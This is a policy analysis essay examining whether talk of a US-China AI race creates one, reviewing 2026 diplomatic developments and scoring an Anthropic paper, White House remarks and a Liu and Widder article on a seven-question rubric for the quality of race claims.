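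Critics of race talk say both that it creates a race and that China isn't racing to superintelligence, and these claims are also in tension. American politicians and companies have been talking about an AI race since at least 2017. If China still wasn't racing to superintelligence by late 2026, the effect of the talk must be weak, slow, or dependent on something else, such as Chinese leaders coming to believe that superintelligence is possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh avoids the tension by saying that repeating the story of a race might yet make it true, but this is a warning about the future, which the record so far can't confirm.

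#### Survey experiments

Researchers can test part of the mechanism by giving randomly chosen groups different information. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two such experiments on Americans' views of autonomous weapons. People were significantly more willing to develop these weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so. This is good evidence that believing a rival is competing can increase public support for joining the race.

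In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some respondents then read another message, such as one about staying ahead of China or one about the risks of an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantage. Many respondents did not see the two policies as conflicting. Because everyone, including the comparison group, had read about the arms race, the experiment can't show whether race language itself changed their answers.

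Both experiments measured the opinions of ordinary Americans. The claim that talking about an AI race creates one also needs evidence about Chinese officials, who are unlikely to take part in a survey experiment.

#### Researchers of Chinese descent

Critics argue that describing AI as a race with China also harms scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States, because colleagues and officials may start to treat them as potential spies. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 Chinese American researchers after the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 per cent were afraid to do research.

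The survey covered many fields and asked about prosecutions and government policy, not speeches about an AI race, so it supports the argument only indirectly. The people who felt most worried may also have been the most likely to reply. Still, the potential loss is large, because about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Driving them away would undermine the goal of winning a race.

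The government faces real espionage. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while working with Chinese companies. Such cases call for better security and for investigating people based on the evidence against them rather than their ancestry.

### The dialogue with China

Events in 2026 suggest that race talk does not make cooperation between the United States and China impossible. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. On 26 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump had declared "whoever wins AI wins" less than two weeks earlier.

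The two governments did not even use the same name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". But the Chinese government's English statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

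A near miss at sea may have encouraged the agreement. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) retells a CNN report that American forces had prepared that spring to board a Chinese cargo ship after an AI chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear components bound for Iran. A senior analyst stopped the operation at the last moment. CNN published the story on 18 September, and negotiators met two days later. Wang emphasizes the timing but admits that neither government has connected the two events. The May agreement also shows that talks were already planned.

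The incident channel was still mostly an intention in November. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count, and Wang writes that the two sides hadn't settled who would decide whether a threat was serious. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

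Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much harder to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted nine days later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" might mean that an officer chooses each target, or that one approves a list of hundreds without reading it.

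The leaders also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes reported that at the same gathering Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. By early December, the dialogue had produced a principle about military AI, a promised channel and plans to share testing methods, but neither country had agreed to slow anything down. The US trade representative had kept chip controls off the agenda, and the US government tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

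These results count against the strongest claims about race talk. Arbel and Tokson write that cooperation on safety standards and international agreements on military AI are not "conceivable" if the only question is who finishes first. Trump talks as if that were the only question, but he still reached an understanding on military AI. Bessent said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The former officials whom Chow quotes even defend the talks in competitive terms, saying they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

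The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the race limited what Trump was prepared to discuss. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The agreements reached so far fit this pattern, since none of them would slow either country down.

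The dialogue also doesn't show that race talk is harmless, because rivals in a real race have good reasons to talk to each other too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, but the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles.

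## Three texts of 2026 assessed in full

The tests for race claims work better together than separately, because most texts do well on some and badly on others. A reader can combine them into seven questions and score each answer 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 14 points.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the contest named? | No rival or contest | A rival or a contest, but no measure of who is ahead | Rival, contest and measure |
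| Could the claim be false? | Nothing would count against it | Only supporting claims can be checked | Dates, figures or conditions that events could contradict |
| Is the evidence on the rival current and fairly chosen? | No evidence, or neither | One of the two | Both |
| Are other policies compared? | None | Only doing nothing, or objections to the author's own policy | At least one serious alternative, with reasons |
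| Are costs counted? | None | At least one acknowledged | The main costs weighed against the benefits |
| Does the advice pass the reversal test? | Same advice whatever the facts | Depends on some important facts but not others | Changes, in kind or degree, as the facts change |
| Are interests disclosed? | Stake not apparent | Stake easy to guess from who is speaking | Stake stated |

The scores measure how well an author reasons, not whether the conclusion is true. The CIA's 1949 forecast of the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb might have scored well, but it was wrong by nearly four years.

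A brief remark can't be held to the standard of a paper. A president answering a reporter has a few seconds, so it is fairer to score the fullest defence that he or his advisers have given. The total score also treats all seven questions as equally important, although having no evidence about the rival is a bigger fault than failing to mention a shareholding.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

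In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026), Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. It expects AI to match a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. Its main fear is that such AI would let an authoritarian government automate surveillance and repression, which now depend on human enforcers.

The paper attributes the American lead to chips. It says Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and by distilling American models. In one scenario, the United States and its allies close off both routes. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away, and an ability that appears in the United States in 2028 doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, governments do too little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster,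 and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, with more money for enforcement. It also asks for action against distillation, possibly including a law that makes clear the practice is illegal, and for continued promotion of American AI exports. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go better if the United States had a large lead.

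The paper gets 2 for naming the contest. It identifies the rival, divides the competition into four fronts, says model capability matters most, and measures the lead in months.

It also gets 2 for making claims that could be shown to be false. One forecast is that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Its main explanation is testable too. If Chinese companies keep up only because of smuggling, renting and distillation, the gap should widen once the United States blocks all three, as it began trying to do in November. If enforcement works and Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2028, Anthropic will have been wrong. Anthropic could still blame the remaining loopholes, so a good test would need an independent estimate of how many chips still get through.

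The evidence on China is current but not fairly chosen, so it scores 1. The paper cites federal charges over diverted servers worth $2.5 billion and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia. It acknowledges China's talent, data and cheap energy. But it accepts the word of Chinese executives who say they need American chips, including one who called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge", while suggesting that officials and state media who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence Washington. That may be right, but the executives have a motive too, because they want to buy the chips.

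The safety evidence has a similar problem. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and the paper gives no matching count for American ones. It also reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The DeepSeek model was about a year old when the paper came out, but an April 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which the paper also cites, also suggested weaker safeguards.

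The paper scores 1 on comparing policies. Its scenarios pair tighter controls with a large lead, and inaction with a close race. But the United States might tighten controls and find that China keeps up anyway, or do nothing and see China fall behind for lack of chips. Anthropic replies to the common objection that controls push China to build its own chip industry by saying that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls. It also answers the common objection that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to innovate. But it doesn't compare its plan with a different one, such as an agreement to limit the largest training runs.

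The paper also scores 1 on costs. It discusses the possibility that the controls could strengthen China's chip industry, but leaves out American chipmakers' lost sales. It also says that an "overwhelming AI advantage" would deter aggression, but doesn't discuss the risk that a rival might respond with sabotage.

David Sacks raised another possible drawback in July 2026, though he wasn't replying specifically to this paper. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said that calling Chinese open models "tainted" by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. His examples were Cursor and Thinking Machines, two American companies that had built on Kimi K2.5. Anthropic's paper doesn't ask for a ban on using such models, but penalties for distillation could make American companies wary of them, depending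 on how Congress wrote the law.

The text scores 1 on the reversal test because its advice depends on whether China can make its own chips but not on how far behind China is. Careful readers could disagree about this score, as explained below.

The paper gets 1 for disclosing interests. Anthropic's name is on it, so readers can guess that the company would benefit, but the paper doesn't explain how its requests would help Anthropic commercially.

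The paper scores 9 out of 14. In its defence, few policy papers compare every option, and Anthropic answers its opponents' most common objections. The evidence on smuggling and rented chips comes largely from prosecutors and journalists, not from the company. Anthropic also claims only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", which is more careful than most race claims.

### The White House's rejection of a slowdown

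On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising the subject. He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang). Over the next few days he called the fears "a hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Garekar).

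Sacks, by then co-chairman of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave a fuller defence online. He told the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary, but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He also opposed a government approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. In his view, companies already have a selfish reason to be careful, because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a serious cyberattack. He told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

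Trump opposed a slowdown because of China. Sacks didn't mind one if the companies chose it, and the parts of his post that Constantin and Garekar quote don't mention China. But a voluntary slowdown by all the leading American developers would give China as much time as one ordered by Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that the companies calling for a slowdown build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China. If Trump is right about the race, Sacks should have urged them to keep going.

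Trump and Sacks also disagreed about what the companies wanted. Trump thought strong regulation would ruin them, whereas Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. These views conflict, because the same rules are very unlikely to both ruin a company and protect it.

The scores below give the White House credit for whichever of the two did better on each question.

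It gets 1 for naming the contest. Trump named China, but not which AI contest he meant or what the winner would get.

It also gets 1 for making claims that could be false. Trump's claim that the United States was leading can be checked, and most measures supported it. Sacks's claim about liability could be tested by looking at whether companies delay risky releases when their lawyers expect to be sued. But "Whoever wins AI wins" can't be checked without a definition of winning.

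The White House gets 0 for evidence on the rival, because neither man offered any in these statements.

It gets 2 for comparing policies, the only 2 in this column. Sacks considered voluntary restraint, an antitrust exemption, government approval and product liability, and gave reasons for preferring some to others. His conclusion is still open to challenge, because courts usually award damages only after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay more than it has. These limits matter a lot if AI agents could do as much damage as Amodei fears.

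Constantin notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so its makers may have to pay for harm from a defect even if they weren't careless. But the EU also regulates AI models directly, so it is a precedent for using liability alongside regulation. In August, Kahn (2026) replied to Sacks in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, arguing that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. (The DMV licenses American drivers.)

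Sacks was less convincing when he told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way. In the same post he said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". Antitrust law tends to forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Within a week, Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that plaintiffs were suing the four companies, alleging that their coordinated slowdown was illegal and had made subscriptions less valuable. The suit may fail, but it shows that the companies faced a real legal risk.

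Sacks had a better point about the breadth of the companies' request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they sought as broad, and "moat-digging" means keeping competitors out. A narrow exemption for specific safety measures might have met both concerns.

The White House gets 1 for counting costs. Trump said the feared events "won't happen", which treats going fast as harmless. Sacks accepted that unreleased models might be "scary enough" to justify slowing down, and that a damaging cyberattack was possible. But he discussed the attack more as an expense for the company than as a disaster for the people it would hit.

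It scores 0 on the reversal test. In June, Sacks said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that too much regulation could end that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which made China look closer. Sacks again recommended "permissionless innovation", with risks handled "in a targeted way". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) called this the same prescription he had championed for years. In September, Trump treated the American lead as a reason not to slow down.

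In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to an earlier version of Sacks's argument. He accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. He is probably right about the past, since the United States had no federal laws specifically on AI safety. Sacks could answer that he was warning about future rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave that warning on the same day as Trump's remark, saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

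The White House gets 0 for disclosing interests. In the passages that Constantin and Garekar quote, Sacks examines the companies' motives but not his own, although he had invested in several AI companies. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warnings had helped to start the debate, was "orchestrated". Even if the resignation was orchestrated, Coxon's warnings could still be correct.

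The total is 5 out of 14. Trump's remark alone would get about 2, which reflects how short his answer was as much as how well he reasoned.

The best defence of the White House is that Sacks's case doesn't depend on the race. His points about cartels and liability would be just as strong if China had no AI industry, so his failure to give evidence about China doesn't weaken them. The administration was also more cautious in practice than Trump's words suggest. Garekar reports that in June it used export control law to block Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that people could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. An administration that always put the race first would probably not have held back two of America's most advanced models.

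Trump's answer is also evidence about Anthropic's paper, which argues that governments may be reluctant to regulate when China is close behind. If so, a larger lead should make them more willing to regulate. Trump believed the United States was ahead, but he gave the lead as a reason not to slow down. This isn't a full test, because the lead was much shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. But it suggests that a president could try to keep a lead instead of using it to improve safety.

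### Liu and Widder's attack on the race idea

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder published *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* on 16 November 2026, the week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They argue that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. They write, "The race is not a fact that the commentary describes". They draw on their own study of how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1: the US government, Chinese state media, Reddit users, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

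They found that each group saw something different in DeepSeek's Nvidia chips. These were H800s, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under the export controls. American officials saw a leaking chokepoint, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua saw a failed blockade. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, which had just fallen, wiping nearly $600 billion off the company's value in a day. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

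Liu and Widder think that talk and hardware reinforce each other. People use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite these as proof of the race. For example, export controls led to a weaker chip, the H800. When a Chinese laboratory did well with it, American officials took the result as a reason for more controls. Similarly, people fund data centres because they believe better AI needs ever more compute, and the data centres then seem to confirm that belief.

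This argument describes how race talk works and doesn't propose a policy, so the questions about other policies, costs and the reversal test don't apply, and its maximum score is 8.

The article gets 1 for naming the contest. It is clear about the two countries, but it switches between "AI race" and "AI arms race" and doesn't separate military AI, AGI and the market. Its main example is a commercial model, which can't show whether the two armies are racing.

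It also gets 1 for making claims that could be false. Other researchers could check the comparison by reading the same documents and posts. The claim that the race isn't a fact is much harder to test. If China built the world's largest data centre, a believer in the race would call this proof, and Liu and Widder could call it another turn of the cycle. To make the claim testable, Liu and Widder would need to say what China could do that would count as real racing.

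Differences between the four groups don't show that there is no race either. The chip could at once be a failing chokepoint, a sign of Chinese skill, a product tied to Nvidia's software and a worry for shareholders. The article's full title adds that technology enthusiasts in both countries "know" the arms race is unhinged, which goes further than the evidence about chips. An engineer who writes that DeepSeek still depends on CUDA, for example, may firmly believe in the race and think China is losing it.

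Evidence on the rival gets 1, because Liu and Widder chose it fairly but much of it was old. They read official and public sources in both countries, including Chinese ones that few American writers on the race use. But most of the evidence dates from early 2025, and they mention Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, mainly to say that people reacted to it with the same question. Their study also shows what people said about Chinese AI, which can't establish what China is building.

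The article gets 1 for disclosing interests, for the same reason as Anthropic's paper. Readers can see that Liu and Widder are presenting their own study and can guess that they want it to be influential.

The article scores 4 out of 8. Its best defence is that the score rests on too literal a reading of its main sentence. Liu and Widder may mean that the race depends for its existence on what people say about it, not that the two countries aren't competing. If so, evidence about talk is the right kind of evidence. But if talk leads both countries to build data centres and restrict each other's companies, they end up in a real competition, and "Who is winning?" becomes a reasonable question, though not the only one.

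Their best point is about how American officials reacted to R1. Before its release, officials wanted more data centres because better AI seemed to need far more compute. R1 then did well with much less compute than people had assumed its American rivals needed, yet officials argued for building even faster. This is close to a failed reversal test. Officials could answer that cheaper AI may increase use so much that total demand for compute rises, but readers can reasonably ask whether they were making this argument before R1.

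People who want to use Liu and Widder's article to oppose a particular policy, such as export controls, would have to compare the policy's benefits and costs themselves. A critique in Lawfare is a better starting point. It accepts that American superiority in AI can have some benefit, and recommends that governments weigh that benefit against the costs of each policy, as they do for other technologies. This leaves open the possibility that some policies to stay ahead are worth their costs.

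### The scores compared

| Question | Anthropic | White House | Liu and Widder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest named | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Could be false | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence on the rival | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other policies compared | 1 | 2 | n/a |
| Costs counted | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| Reversal test | 1 | 0 | n/a |
| Interests disclosed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 8 |

Anthropic scores 6 in total on the four questions that apply to all three texts, Liu and Widder score 4, and the White House scores 2. The order partly reflects the texts' length and purpose. Anthropic wrote a long paper for policymakers, Liu and Widder wrote a short article, and Trump and Sacks made a few remarks and posts. No text scores 2 for its evidence on China or for disclosing interests, so a reader would need to look elsewhere for both.

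Anthropic's score on the reversal test depends on which fact the reader reverses. If China were 18 months behind instead of a few, Anthropic would still want chip controls, since its favourable scenario has the United States 12 to 24 months ahead with the controls in force. A reader who reverses this fact gives 0, and the total falls to 8. If China could make as many advanced chips as Nvidia, controls on American chips would do little to slow China down, and the paper's main argument for them would fail. A reader who reverses this fact gives 2, and the total rises to 10.

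Both readers applied the test correctly. Which answer is more helpful depends on how someone uses the paper. If a senator cites it to argue that China is catching up and so chip controls are needed, the 0 is more relevant, because Anthropic would want the controls anyway. If the senator argues that controls will work because China can't make enough chips, the 2 is more relevant, and the next thing to check is how many chips China can make.
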